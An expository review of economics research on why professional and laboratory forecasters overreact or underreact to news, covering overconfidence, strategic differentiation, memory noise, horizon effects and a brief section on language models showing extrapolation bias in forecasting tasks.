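Forecasters may not report what they believe. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen analyzed a contest in which only the most accurate forecaster wins. Moving a forecast slightly away from one's best estimate hardly reduces the chance of being right, but it reduces the number of rivals with the same forecast. Contestants therefore exaggerate their private information. Ottaviani and Sørensen also considered forecasters who stay close to the consensus to protect their reputations.

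Gemmi and Valchev combine both motives in one formula. Each forecaster chooses the forecast F that minimizes the expected value of

(F − x)² − λ(F − consensus)²

If λ is positive, she wants to be accurate but also different from the others, while a negative λ means she wants to stay close to them. The individual slope is negative only if λ is positive. A negative λ would make forecasters give too little weight to private news, so individuals would underreact, but in most series they overreact.

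With λ at 0.5, forecasters in the example give the private signal a weight of 0.29 and the public signal a weight of 0.14, the same weights the overconfident forecaster uses. In this model, wanting to stand out has the same effect as believing that the variance of one's private noise is 1 − λ times its true value. The weights alone therefore can't show whether forecasters are overconfident or exaggerating on purpose.

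To distinguish the two, Gemmi and Valchev looked at forecasts by economists at the US Federal Reserve, who have less reason to stand out because they prepare their forecasts for the Fed's policymakers and the public sees them only after about five years. Of the 11 variables in these forecasts that also appear in the *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, only the two kinds of government consumption showed clear overreaction. For nominal GDP, the slope was 0.18 (standard error 0.15), compared with −0.22 in the panel.

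This supports the strategic explanation less than it might seem. The Federal Reserve's economists produce one forecast together. Pooling their views cancels out some private noise, so their joint forecast might show little overreaction even if each of them was overconfident. Members of the committee that sets US interest rates don't compete for clients either, yet Cornand and colleagues found that they overreact strongly as individuals.

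Gemmi and Valchev also found that panelists underreact more to last quarter's consensus than to the latest official figure. Panelists might do this because they want their forecasts to differ from others' or because they think other forecasters know less than they do.

The Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes its answers anonymously, which should remove much of the reward for standing out. But Gemmi and Valchev argue that panelists find it convenient to submit the same forecasts that they publish elsewhere under their own names. Their model implies that the true spread of panelists' beliefs is 20 to 80 percent smaller than the spread of their reported forecasts. The published version of *Biased surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about motives.

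### Noisy attention and memory

The models of sluggish consensus forecasts assume that people perceive new information imperfectly but remember perfectly what they knew before. *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise* (Sung, 2024) drops the assumption of perfect memory. If forecasters can't recall everything behind their old beliefs, those beliefs are less reliable, and it makes sense to rely more on new signals.

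Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about x has a variance of 1 and her new signal has a noise variance of 2. With perfect memory, her gain is one third. If uncertainty about what she used to believe raises the variance to 2, her gain becomes one half. This is the correct response given what she remembers, but a researcher with a record of her previous forecast will see that she revised it too much.

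Individual overreaction and consensus underreaction can then occur together. For example, if everyone starts from the same old forecast, which has a variance of 2 across cases, and each person remembers it with independent noise, also with a variance of 2, the individual slope is −0.5. Errors of memory and perception cancel out across the crowd, and the consensus slope is about +0.33.

*Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2024) develops a related model in which remembering takes effort, and uses it to explain overreaction in a laboratory experiment. This model also implies that people give recent news too much weight.

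In Sung's model, public news works much like private news because each forecaster perceives the same data release with her own error. The model also predicts that forecasts react sharply to news at first, and that the effect then fades as forecasters forget the information. The diagnostic model also predicts a sharp reaction that partly reverses, so the general shape of the path doesn't distinguish the two models.

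Sung could fit the model to eight of nine macroeconomic variables. She left out the ninth, the three-month Treasury bill rate, because individuals don't overreact when they forecast it. The good fit for the other eight isn't independent evidence for the model, because Sung chose its two adjustable parameters to match the two slopes.

Professionals can also easily look up their last forecast. Sung responds that the problem is the difficulty of retaining and interpreting large amounts of complex information, rather than ordinary forgetfulness. An economist might have last quarter's number on file and still not remember everything that led to it. Adam and colleagues' finding that panelists stay too close to their previous forecasts is a more serious problem for the memory explanation, because noisy memory should make panelists rely less on those forecasts.

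### Smoothing the annual outlook

A forecaster who dislikes changing her mind usually revises too little, which makes the individual slope positive. But *Overreaction Through Expectation Smoothing* (Bürgi and Ortiz, 2022) shows that such smoothing can also cause overreaction if forecasters smooth their annual forecasts more than their quarterly ones.

Suppose an economist expects growth of 2 percent in every quarter of the year, and the first quarter comes in at 3. She has already told clients that the year will average 2 percent and isn't ready to change that forecast. To keep the average, she lowers her forecast for the last quarter to 1 percent, even though strong growth in the first quarter may be good news for the rest of the year. When she later reconsiders the annual forecast, she raises her forecast for the last quarter again. The earlier cut counts as overreaction because growth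 then tends to exceed the lower forecast.

The real GDP forecasts in the *Survey of Professional Forecasters* show such reversals. For forecasts one quarter ahead, an individual who raises their forecast by one point tends to then lower it by 0.26 points. When the consensus rises by one point, it tends to then rise by another 0.38 points. When statisticians revise past GDP upward, panelists also tend to raise their forecast for the current quarter and lower the one for three quarters later.

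Across many variables, though, this offsetting is weak. If a panelist raises her current-quarter forecast by one point and leaves her forecasts for the next two quarters unchanged, she lowers her forecast for the quarter after that by only about 0.02 points on average. When Bürgi and Ortiz included diagnostic expectations in their model and estimated it for real GDP, smoothing explained about 40 to 80 percent of the overreaction, depending on how they measured it. The wide range and the focus on a single variable make it hard to say how important smoothing is overall.

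Fuhrer (2018), in *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, concludes that individuals underreact to new information rather than overreact. He found that professionals in the United States and the euro area, as well as US households, tie their revisions to their own previous forecasts, whereas an efficient revision should depend only on news. He considers the error-on-revision coefficient a weak test of whether people overreact or underreact.

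But overreaction can also create a link between revisions and previous forecasts. If last quarter's forecast was too high because the forecaster overreacted, they will tend to lower it this quarter. Adam and colleagues' results suggest that Fuhrer is partly right. Panelists hold on to their old forecasts too much and are often slow to use public news, but they also overreact to the rest of their information.

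### Paying attention to only some components

A 2021 study by Kohlhas and Walther, which Broer and Kohlhas summarize, found that forecasters extrapolate too much from recent outcomes even though the consensus underreacts to news in general. Kohlhas and Walther attribute this to selective attention, with forecasters watching the parts of the economy that rise and fall with overall growth and neglecting the parts that offset them.

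For example, suppose next year's growth depends only on the economy's underlying strength, z. This year's sales add 2z + u to growth, where u is a one-time boost, and imports subtract z. Growth this year is therefore z + u. If z and u are independent and each has a variance of 1, someone who watches only sales should estimate z as 0.4 times sales. Her error is

z − 0.4(2z + u) = 0.2z − 0.4u

The covariance between this error and this year's growth is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. She therefore seems to overreact to recent growth, because she can't tell a one-time boost from lasting strength.

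However, her revision is 0.4 times sales, and because she makes the best use of the information she pays attention to, its covariance with her error is zero. Her individual slope is therefore also zero. This kind of selective attention can help explain extrapolation, but not the negative individual slopes in the surveys. It also requires forecasters to neglect the total growth figure, even though the survey form shows panelists the latest figure for growth. In the example, anyone who compared sales with total growth could work out z exactly.

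### Overestimated persistence and delayed overshooting

Forecasters may also overestimate how long shocks last. *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* (Angeletos, Huo and Sastry, 2021) combines this mistake with overconfidence in private information to explain the path of forecasts after a shock. A single coefficient from a regression of forecast errors on forecast revisions does not show that path.

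Suppose a shock raises a variable by one point, and 80 percent of the effect remains each quarter. Forecasters think that 90 percent remains. They see the variable through private noise and have a gain of one half. The average forecast then develops as follows:

| Quarters since the shock | Average forecast for next quarter | Outcome next quarter | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | +0.35 |
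| 1 | 0.56 | 0.64 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.33 | −0.07 |

At first the consensus is too low, because forecasters are unsure whether their signals are real news or noise. As evidence accumulates, they recognize the shock but overestimate its persistence, so the consensus becomes too high. If they knew the true persistence, the consensus would approach the outcome from below without overshooting. The basic diagnostic model doesn't produce this delayed overshooting either, as long as all the news is private and θ is below its limit.

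According to Adam and colleagues, Angeletos, Huo and Sastry found delayed overshooting in survey forecasts after economic shocks. The earlier result for oil supply shocks in the euro area is consistent with this. Extrapolating the latest movement in a consensus forecast is therefore risky. Soon after a shock, the consensus may need to move further in the same direction, but a year later it may already have gone too far.

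### Comparing the explanations

Overconfidence in private information best explains why panelists overreact to the part of their revisions that public releases don't account for and often underreact to the releases themselves. A wish to stand out explains this nearly as well, and forecasters could easily have both. Overestimated persistence explains a different pattern, the late overshooting of the consensus, so it complements overconfidence.

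| Mechanism | Reaction to private news | Reaction to public news | Best evidence for | Best evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic expectations | Too strong | Too strong | Negative individual slopes in most series | Panelists underreact to much public news |
| Overconfidence in private information | Too strong | Usually too weak, but can be too strong if forecasters also underrate others | Overreaction to the part of revisions not explained by public releases | Requires very large overconfidence |
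| Wish to stand out | Too strong | Too weak | Little overreaction in Federal Reserve staff forecasts | Interest-rate setters overreact without competing for clients |
| Wish to stay near the consensus | Too weak | Too strong | Forecasters have reputations to protect | Implies positive individual slopes |
| Noisy attention and memory | Too strong compared with the recorded old forecast | Similar, because each person perceives it differently | One model produces both slopes in eight of nine variables | Panelists stay too close to their old forecasts |
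| Smoothing the annual outlook | Near-term news can move later quarters the wrong way | The same | Later quarters fall when statisticians revise GDP upward | Offsetting is very weak across variables |
| Selective attention | Correct for the components watched | Too strong for recent outcomes, too weak for neglected components | Extrapolation from recent outcomes | Implies individual slopes of zero |
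| Overestimated persistence | Too weak at first in the consensus, too strong later | Too strong | Average forecasts overshoot well after a shock | Forecasters do distinguish between more and less persistent series |

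## Why overreaction grows with the forecast horizon

In most of the explanations so far, each forecaster has a fixed tendency to overreact. But short-range forecasts often underreact and long-range forecasts often overreact, even within the same profession. Some long-range consensus forecasts overreact too.

### Company earnings

In *Sticky Expectations and the Profitability Anomaly*, Bouchaud, Krüger and colleagues (2018) studied stock analysts' forecasts of companies' earnings (profit per share) for about 54,000 company-years between 1989 and 2015. For each company, they calculated the forecast revision by taking the median forecast of the coming fiscal year's earnings and subtracting the median forecast of the same earnings made a year earlier. The slope of forecast errors on these revisions was 0.165, so when the median forecast rose by a dollar, earnings came in about 17 cents above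 the new forecast on average.

Stale forecasts can't explain the consensus underreaction, because Bouchaud and colleagues counted only forecasts issued within 45 days of the company's last annual results, and analysts rarely resubmitted an old number. The spread of information across analysts can't fully explain it either, because individual analysts underreact too. For 6,938 analysts tested separately, the average weight on the old forecast was 0.16, close to the 0.14 implied by the consensus slope. More than a quarter seemed to overreact, but some of that is chance, because there were only about 23 observations per analyst.

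Analysts also forecast long-term growth, which is the annual growth in a company's earnings over its next full business cycle, or about three to five years. *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019) studied the average of these forecasts for US-listed companies from 1981 to 2016. It ranked companies by forecast growth each December. In the top tenth, analysts expected earnings to grow by 39 percent a year, but earnings grew by about 12 percent a year over the next five years.

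Such a large miss could come from general optimism about exciting companies, so a better test is whether changes in the forecasts predict the errors. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues report this test in *Internet Appendix for “Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns”*, controlling for the company's current earnings. When they measured actual growth over five years, the slope of the errors on forecast changes was between −0.14 and −0.18, depending on whether the changes covered the past one, two or three years. When they measured growth over three years, none of the slopes was clearly different from zero.

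They also used the same changes in long-term growth forecasts to predict errors in forecasts of earnings one, three and five years ahead. The table gives the slopes, with standard errors in brackets:

| Change in the long-term growth forecast over | Earnings one year ahead | Three years ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past year | 0.08 (0.06) | −0.32 (0.13) | −0.59 (0.14) |
| The past two years | 0.16 (0.03) | 0.13 (0.07) | −0.02 (0.08) |
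| The past three years | 0.08 (0.02) | −0.07 (0.05) | −0.21 (0.09) |

In every row, the slope falls as the horizon gets longer. The sizes of these slopes aren't comparable with others in the literature, because the errors here are relative to the company's sales. But each row measures news the same way at every horizon, so the measure can't explain the slope's change from positive to negative. The companies may differ somewhat between horizons, because some leave the data within five years.

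The long-term consensus probably overreacts because companies publish their earnings, which makes much of the news public. After several years of fast growth, the chance that a company is the next Google does rise but remains small. Bordalo and colleagues found that the top tenth contained more exceptional performers than the other groups, but far fewer than analysts expected.

### Interest rates

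Similarly, individuals underreact when they forecast three-month interest rates and seem to overreact when they forecast ten-year rates. In *Maturity Increasing Over-reaction and Bond Market Puzzles*, d’Arienzo (2020) extended the comparison to US government bonds with maturities (the time until the government repays the loan) of up to 30 years. Individual Blue Chip forecasters overreacted at every maturity from one year up, and more strongly at 20 and 30 years than at shorter maturities, but the median forecast underreacted at every maturity.

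All of these forecasts were for the next quarter, so the forecast horizon in the usual sense didn't change. But a 30-year rate depends partly on the short-term rates investors expect over the next 30 years, so anyone forecasting it for next quarter has to judge how today's news affects the distant future.

### National economies up to ten years ahead

The broadest evidence is in *Overreaction and forecast horizon*, the study of average forecasts from 89 countries. Halperin and Mazlish pooled forecasts of inflation and of growth in GDP, consumption and investment. They rescaled each series so that countries with wild swings, such as Venezuela, didn't dominate the results. They then predicted errors from both the latest revision and the previous forecast:

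| Year forecast | Coefficient on revision | Coefficient on previous forecast | Cut in squared error from correcting for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.16 (0.03) | −0.06 (0.02) | 2% |
| Next year | 0.04 (0.03) | −0.10 (0.04) | 11% |
| Two years ahead | −0.06 (0.03) | −0.13 (0.03) | 18% |
| Five years ahead | −0.10 (0.02) | −0.17 (0.03) | 16% |
| Six to ten years ahead | −0.21 (0.02) | −0.44 (0.04) | 22% |

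The negative coefficients on the previous forecast mean that, at every horizon, unusually high forecasts tend to be too high and unusually low ones too low. This is true even of current-year forecasts, which underreact to the latest news. The pattern across horizons holds in both rich and emerging economies, in both halves of the sample, and when Halperin and Mazlish drop every forecast whose horizon includes the 2008 financial crisis.

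Overreaction doesn't grow steadily from the first quarter onward, though. Alves and colleagues' estimates for US inflation imply that the consensus underreacts more as the horizon lengthens over the first few quarters.

### How a small mistake about persistence grows

The simplest explanation is again that forecasters overestimate how long shocks last. Suppose news raises inflation by one point, and 80 percent of the effect carries over from each year to the next. The table compares the correct revisions with those of forecasters who make one of two mistakes. Some think 90 percent carries over. Others know the true persistence but wrongly conclude that the long-run average has risen by 0.2 points.

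| Years ahead | Correct revision | Revision if forecasters think 90 percent carries over | Revision if forecasters raise the long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

If 80 percent of a shock carries over from each year to the next but forecasters think 90 percent does, a ninth of their revision for next year is excessive, and more than two-thirds of their revision for ten years ahead is. The excessive share grows because they repeat the same small mistake for every year of the forecast.

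Measured in points, however, this error is largest about six years ahead and then shrinks, because even these forecasters expect inflation to return to normal eventually. Halperin and Mazlish found the strongest overreaction at the longest horizon, so they prefer the second mistake as the explanation, since its effect keeps growing with the horizon. They take this idea from *Overreaction and Working Memory*, by Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, in which laboratory participants also overreacted more at longer horizons.

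In the example, only 11 percent of the original shock remains after ten years, so forecasting a persistent series ten years ahead is much like forecasting a series with almost no persistence one year ahead. Individuals tend to overreact more to news about less persistent series, so they could be making the same mistake when they forecast further ahead.

None of this explains why people underreact when they forecast short-term interest rates. Wang (2019), in *Under- and Overreaction in Yield Curve Expectations*, suggests that forecasters can't keep track of how persistent each rate is, so their estimates of persistence move toward the average across all rates. Suppose the true quarterly persistence is 0.95 for a short-term rate and 0.85 for a long-term rate, and forecasters use 0.90 for both. After a one-point shock, they expect 0.66 points to remain a year later. In fact, 0.81 points remain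 for the short-term rate and 0.52 for the long-term rate, so forecasters underreact when predicting the short-term rate and overreact when predicting the long-term rate. Few other explanations account for both errors with a single mistake.

### Why greater uncertainty can increase overreaction

d'Arienzo offers a different explanation, based on diagnostic expectations. In the version described earlier, news moves a bell curve without changing its width. d'Arienzo instead compares the forecaster's current beliefs with the wider bell curve that describes the variable's long-run behavior.

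News about the near future rules out most outcomes and leaves a narrow curve. Extreme outcomes then have almost no probability, so exaggerating them barely moves the forecast. News about the distant future rules out much less, which leaves more room for exaggeration. If r is the share of the long-run variance that remains after the news, the forecaster exaggerates the gap between the rational forecast and the long-run average by a fraction

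ψ = θr / (1 + θ − θr)

When θ is 0.5, ψ is 7 percent if a fifth of the variance remains, 20 percent if half remains and 43 percent if nine-tenths remains. As the remaining share, r, approaches one, ψ approaches θ. A forecaster with one fixed θ can therefore overreact very little to news about next year and a lot to news about the next decade.

The formula can't produce underreaction, because ψ is never negative when θ is positive. But d'Arienzo also inferred investors' beliefs from bond prices and found underreaction at short maturities. Inferring beliefs this way requires strong assumptions about investors' attitudes to risk, so I put more weight on the survey forecasts.

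### Noise

Long-range forecasts may also contain more random error. De Silva and Thesmar found in *Noise in Expectations* that analysts' earnings forecasts are more accurate than statistical forecasts at short horizons but less accurate at longer ones. Analysts' information gives them about the same advantage at every horizon, but the noise and bias in their forecasts increase steadily with the horizon. De Silva and Thesmar suggest that analysts who can't work out much about a distant year use a rough default number, which is biased and varies from person to person.

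Noise makes the error-on-revision coefficient negative even if forecasters respond correctly to news. A random upward error in the new forecast raises the revision and lowers the forecast error (the outcome minus the forecast) by the same amount. Suppose real news gives revisions a variance of 1, and the old and new forecasts each contain independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The coefficient is then −0.1/1.2, or about −0.08. News is usually less informative about a distant year, so suppose the variance from real news is only 0.1 there. With the same noise, the coefficient is −0.1/0.3, or about −0.33.

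Halperin and Mazlish doubt that noise explains their results, because forecasters in their data mostly disagree less about years further ahead. This only partly answers the objection. As the example shows, a constant amount of noise can matter more at long horizons because there is less real news. Their use of average forecasts is a stronger reply, because averaging largely cancels out independent noise. Noise is therefore a bigger problem for individual slopes, such as those for 30-year interest rates.

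### Typical news and extreme news

Overreaction depends on the size of the news as well as the horizon. Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022), in *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*, examined 63,601 forecasts of companies' sales growth over the next year. After small and moderate revisions, sales tended to move further in the direction of the revision, so analysts had underreacted. After very large revisions in either direction, they had overreacted. The pattern appeared in the United States and elsewhere, and in most industries.

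Larsen-Hallock and colleagues explain this with a model that combines two kinds of change in sales. Persistent changes follow a bell curve, while temporary changes have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Moderate growth is therefore fairly likely to continue, but extreme growth probably comes from a one-time event, such as a huge order, and should mostly disappear. Analysts in the model ignore this difference and expect the same fraction of any growth to continue.

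Suppose 50 percent of an unusual 4-point rise in growth carries over to the next year, but only 10 percent of a 40-point rise does. An analyst who always expects 30 percent to carry over forecasts 1.2 extra points after the small rise instead of the correct 2, and 12 after the large one instead of the correct 4. The analyst underreacts to the small rise and overreacts to the large one, even though the rule may work reasonably well on average.

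A single slope can hide this pattern because it averages over typical and extreme news. The pattern may also explain some of the difference between horizons. Companies with the highest long-term growth forecasts are mostly young and have often just had several exceptional years, so these forecasts may respond to more extreme news than ordinary one-year forecasts do. The sales study doesn't test this, since it only measures errors in one-year forecasts.

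### Problems with comparing horizons

Long-range forecasts give researchers few independent outcomes. Two five-year forecasts made a year apart share four of their five years, so one boom or recession affects both. The comparison of 39 percent expected growth with 12 percent actual growth avoids this overlap, but it uses only seven starting years, from 1981 to 2011. The 89-country study has 3,221 observations at the longest horizon, but its data begin in 1989 and exclude outcomes from 2020 onward, so they cover only about three decades, and many countries went through the same global events. Anyone who corrects today's long-range forecasts must also wait years to learn whether the correction works.

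The revisions also differ. Bouchaud and colleagues compared two forecasts of the same year's earnings, whereas a long-term growth forecast covers a later period each time analysts update it, so a change in it is not strictly a revision. The change still shouldn't predict errors if analysts use their information well, but its regression slope doesn't measure quite the same thing as theirs.

Some companies leave the data before anyone can check the forecasts made about them. About 40 percent of those in the top tenth for expected growth leave within five years, compared with 30 percent in the bottom tenth. Bordalo and colleagues found similar patterns among the survivors alone, so these exits probably don't create the result, though they make the exact size of the errors less certain.

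The biggest gap in the evidence for national economies is the lack of individual long-range forecasts. If forecasters rely more on shared information at longer horizons, the consensus slope could fall with the horizon even if each person's overreaction stayed the same. Halperin and Mazlish had only averages and a measure of disagreement, so they couldn't separate this from stronger individual overreaction.

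## What laboratory forecasting experiments show

In a forecasting experiment, researchers generate the series themselves and decide what participants see, so they can work out the best possible forecast and compare it with what participants predict. Researchers who study surveys have to estimate how inflation or growth behaves, and they can only guess what each forecaster knew. Experimenters can also pay participants for accuracy, and participants have no clients to impress.

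*Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), first titled *Overreaction and Working Memory*, reports an experiment in which participants overreacted to the latest value of a series. They overreacted more when the series was less persistent or the forecast horizon was longer.

### Forecasting random numbers

In the main experiment, each new number was the previous one multiplied by a fixed persistence, ρ, plus a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20. The software randomly assigned each participant a ρ of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. When ρ is 0, past numbers don't help predict the next one, so the best forecast is always zero. When ρ is 1, shocks never fade, so the best forecast is the latest number.

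Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in a full draft with the same title, report recruiting 207 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Each person saw a chart of 40 past values and then forecast for 40 rounds. In each round, they predicted the next two values and then saw the first of them. The researchers told participants only that the numbers came from a "stable random process." Participants earned $1.80 for about 18 minutes of work, plus an accuracy bonus that would have been about $5 for a perfectly rational forecaster.

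In later experiments, participants also forecast five and ten rounds ahead. Another experiment used 204 electrical engineering and computer science students at MIT and told half of them what kind of equation generated the numbers. The information made no noticeable difference, and the students scored about as well as the Mechanical Turk participants. Practice didn't seem to help much either, since forecasts stayed about equally far from the statistical benchmark throughout the 40 rounds.

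### Implied persistence

If the persistence is 0.6, a latest value 10 points higher should raise the forecast for the next round by 6 points. Participants raised it by about 8.5 points, as if the persistence were 0.85. Afrouzi and colleagues call this 0.85 the implied persistence, and estimate it by regressing forecasts on the latest value. Participants overreact when the implied persistence is above the true one.

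They prefer implied persistence to the error-on-revision slope because the slope doesn't directly measure how much people overreact. Suppose the true persistence is 0. One forecaster always predicts that the next number will be 5 percent of the latest one, another predicts 90 percent, and both predict zero for the number after that. Both have a slope of −1 because all of their revisions are mistakes, even though the first forecaster's mistakes are much smaller. But their implied persistence differs, at 0.05 for the first and 0.90 for the second.

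The slope is also hard to estimate when a rational forecaster would barely revise, and random noise in the reported forecasts makes it negative. But both measures in this experiment showed more overreaction for less persistent series.

Implied persistence works only if the researcher knows how the series behaves and forecasters have no information besides its past values. Other news might lead a professional to raise an inflation forecast by more than the latest figure justifies, and the measure would wrongly count this as overreaction.

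### Why the latest value has too much influence

The best forecast for h rounds ahead is a weighted average:

forecast = ρ^h × latest value + (1 − ρ^h) × long-run average

Participants didn't know the long-run average and had to estimate it from the chart. Afrouzi and colleagues argue that participants start from the latest value because it is "on top of the mind," then correct this estimate by thinking about earlier values, but stop too soon because this takes effort.

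Suppose their estimate of the long-run average ends up a fraction w of the way from the true average to the latest value. When the latest value rises by one point, their forecast then rises by

ρ^h + (1 − ρ^h) × w

The second part is the overreaction. It disappears when ρ is 1, because the long-run average then has no influence on the forecast. If w stays the same, it is largest when ρ is 0. In the full model, w falls when the long-run average matters more, because people then put more effort into estimating it.

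The table compares this explanation with two others. In the adaptive model, people move their forecast a fixed fraction of the way to each new value. The table uses Afrouzi and colleagues' estimates of that fraction, 0.83, and of θ in the diagnostic model, 0.34. The last column shows a simplified version of their own model, with w fixed at 0.55 to fit these data.

| True persistence | Participants' implied persistence | Adaptive model | Diagnostic expectations | Long-run average pulled toward latest value |
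|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adaptive forecasters hardly adjust to the type of series, so when persistence is low they overreact far more than the participants did. Diagnostic forecasters adjust too much to the type of series. They exaggerate only changes that the news justifies, and when persistence is 0 the latest value justifies no change, yet participants still changed their forecasts.

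These results count against diagnostic expectations as a general theory, but less against it as an explanation of the survey forecasts. Most of the economic series in the surveys have a persistence of 0.8 or more, and at that level the diagnostic model matches the short-range forecasts of participants in the experiments well.

Participants also held on to their previous forecasts a little. When Afrouzi and colleagues fitted a model of sluggish forecasting, they estimated a weight of 0.14 on the previous forecast, close to what Bouchaud and colleagues found for stock analysts. So the same person can hold on to an old forecast and still give too much weight to the latest number.

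### Longer horizons and a test of attention

Overestimating persistence would also explain why participants overreacted one round ahead. But as in the earlier inflation example, the effect of that mistake eventually fades at longer horizons, while that of a mistaken long-run average keeps growing. Participants' long-range forecasts responded more strongly than any single mistaken estimate of persistence could explain. Afrouzi and colleagues fitted their own model using only next-round forecasts, and it closely predicted the responses two, five and ten rounds ahead. These predictions are better evidence for the model than its fit to the next-round forecasts, because they designed it with the next-round results in mind.

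They also tried to change what participants were thinking about by having them click on the value from ten rounds earlier before forecasting. In the ordinary version, a latest value 10 points higher raised forecasts for the next round by about 1.5 points too much, averaged across the levels of persistence. With the added click, this excess disappeared. For forecasts two rounds ahead, it fell from 2.1 points to 1.0.

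Drawing a red line at zero on the chart also removed most or all of the excess. But zero was the true long-run average, so participants may have taken the line as a hint. The clicks gave participants no new information, so they are more convincing evidence that attention matters.

### Series with momentum and reversals

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *What Goes Up Must Come Down?*, tested whether people notice the momentum and partial reversals common in economic series. In their series, a shock of 10 points grew to 15 and then shrank to 5, where it stayed. For 50 participants this took 10 periods, and for another 48 it took 50 periods. Participants could look through 100,000 past values but had no calculator, and they earned 50 cents for each forecast within 10 units of the outcome.

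The median participant recognized 60 percent of the reversal in the fast series and none of it in the slow one. In the slow group, 29 percent of participants made forecasts most like those of someone who expects every shock to last forever. Only 6 percent made forecasts that best matched the true process.

Expecting every shock to last forever can make the same person underreact at short horizons and overreact at long ones, a pattern also seen in forecasts of company earnings. Suppose a shock of 10 points grows to 15 and eventually settles at 5. Someone who forecasts 10 for every future period will be 5 too low at the peak and 5 too high in the long run.

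This is compatible with the finding that people do best with persistent series. In the experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, expecting no reversal was almost right for the most persistent series, whereas the slow series here reversed just as much as the fast one but took longer.

People can also underreact in a laboratory when a series is unstable. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 2011 experiment by Kremer and others in which participants forecast the next day's demand for a product. It reports that when demand was stable, participants should have ignored the latest surprise, but they moved their forecasts 59 percent of the way toward it. When demand was unstable, they should have moved 94 percent of the way but moved only 89 percent. The underreaction is much smaller than the overreaction, but both fit Wang's suggestion that people treat different series too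 much alike.

### Adding private signals

Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, test whether a group can underreact while its members overreact, which none of the experiments above does. They had 124 students at the University of Osaka forecast the current and next values of a series with a long-run average of 75. Half of the students received a private signal of the current value before forecasting it. The noise in the signals was as variable as the shocks to the series, so a Bayesian forecaster's gain would have been one half.

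Unlike most earlier participants, the students knew the full equation, including the persistence and the size of the shocks and noise, and had to pass a quiz on it before starting. In the table, implied persistence measures how much a student's forecast of the next value rises with their forecast of the current one. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Information | True persistence | Individual slope | Implied persistence |
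|---|---|---|---|
| Past values only | 0 | −0.68 (0.11) | 0.64 |
| Past values only | 0.6 | −0.38 (0.14) | 0.76 |
| Past values and private signals | 0 | −0.31 (0.07) | 0.54 |
| Past values and private signals | 0.6 | −0.32 (0.05) | 0.68 |

Individuals overreacted in all four groups, but the consensus underreacted only when students had private signals. Everyone in a group forecast the same series, so this experiment reproduces both survey findings and supports the explanation that they differ because information is scattered among forecasters.

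The result in the first row is surprising because the best forecast was always 75, and the students had the equation that implied it. The slope of −0.68 may partly reflect noise, so the implied persistence of 0.64 is better evidence of a real mistake.

Duffy and colleagues conclude that most students overestimated persistence. They estimate that, among the students who overreacted, this mistake contributed to the overreaction in 80 percent, while overconfidence alone explained it in 13 percent. However, in their model, overestimating persistence implies a slope of zero for the group with private signals and a true persistence of 0. That group's actual slope was −0.31, so overconfidence or noise in the answers probably contributed too.

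In the professional surveys, overconfidence in private information seems to matter more. One possible reason is that the students knew exactly how noisy their signals were, while an economist has to judge how reliable a conversation with a client is.

### Language models as participants

Some language models overreact to the same kind of series. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave Qwen3-32B, a model with freely downloadable weights, 40 past values as text and asked it to predict the next two changes. They then tried two instructions, one to act as a "sophisticated rational investor" and one that explained extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it. Finally, they trained the model on about 30,000 examples with the best forecasts as the correct answers. The table gives the error-on-revision slopes:

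| True persistence | Original model | Told to be rational | Warned about extrapolation | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.46 | −0.47 | −0.44 | −0.07 |
| 1 | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.15 | −0.03 |

Like people, the model overreacted most when forecasting the least persistent series. The instructions helped little or not at all, but after training none of the slopes differed significantly from zero. The test series were new to the model but had the same six levels of persistence as the training series. The model can therefore learn this task, but it might still overreact in other kinds of forecast.

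Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave charts instead of text to six language models and measured the persistence their forecasts implied. Next-value forecasts from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied close to the true persistence. Smaller models from the same companies overestimated it, especially for less persistent series. At five periods ahead, the three larger models overestimated it too. Telling these models what kind of equation generated the numbers made their next-value forecasts worse, although the same information had no effect on the MIT students. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

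Gao and colleagues suspect that language models extrapolate because they learned to do so from financial writing. If so, people and language models can make similar mistakes for different reasons, and a model of human memory or attention needs more support than a good fit to people's forecasts. The clicking experiment provides some of that additional support.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Professional forecasters know far more about the economy than Mechanical Turk participants know about the random series they forecast. Professionals can use statistical software and often have a reasonable idea of the long-run average. For inflation, a central bank's target may work like the red line. The MIT students' results show that technical training alone doesn't remove overreaction, but those students had no experience with the series they were forecasting.

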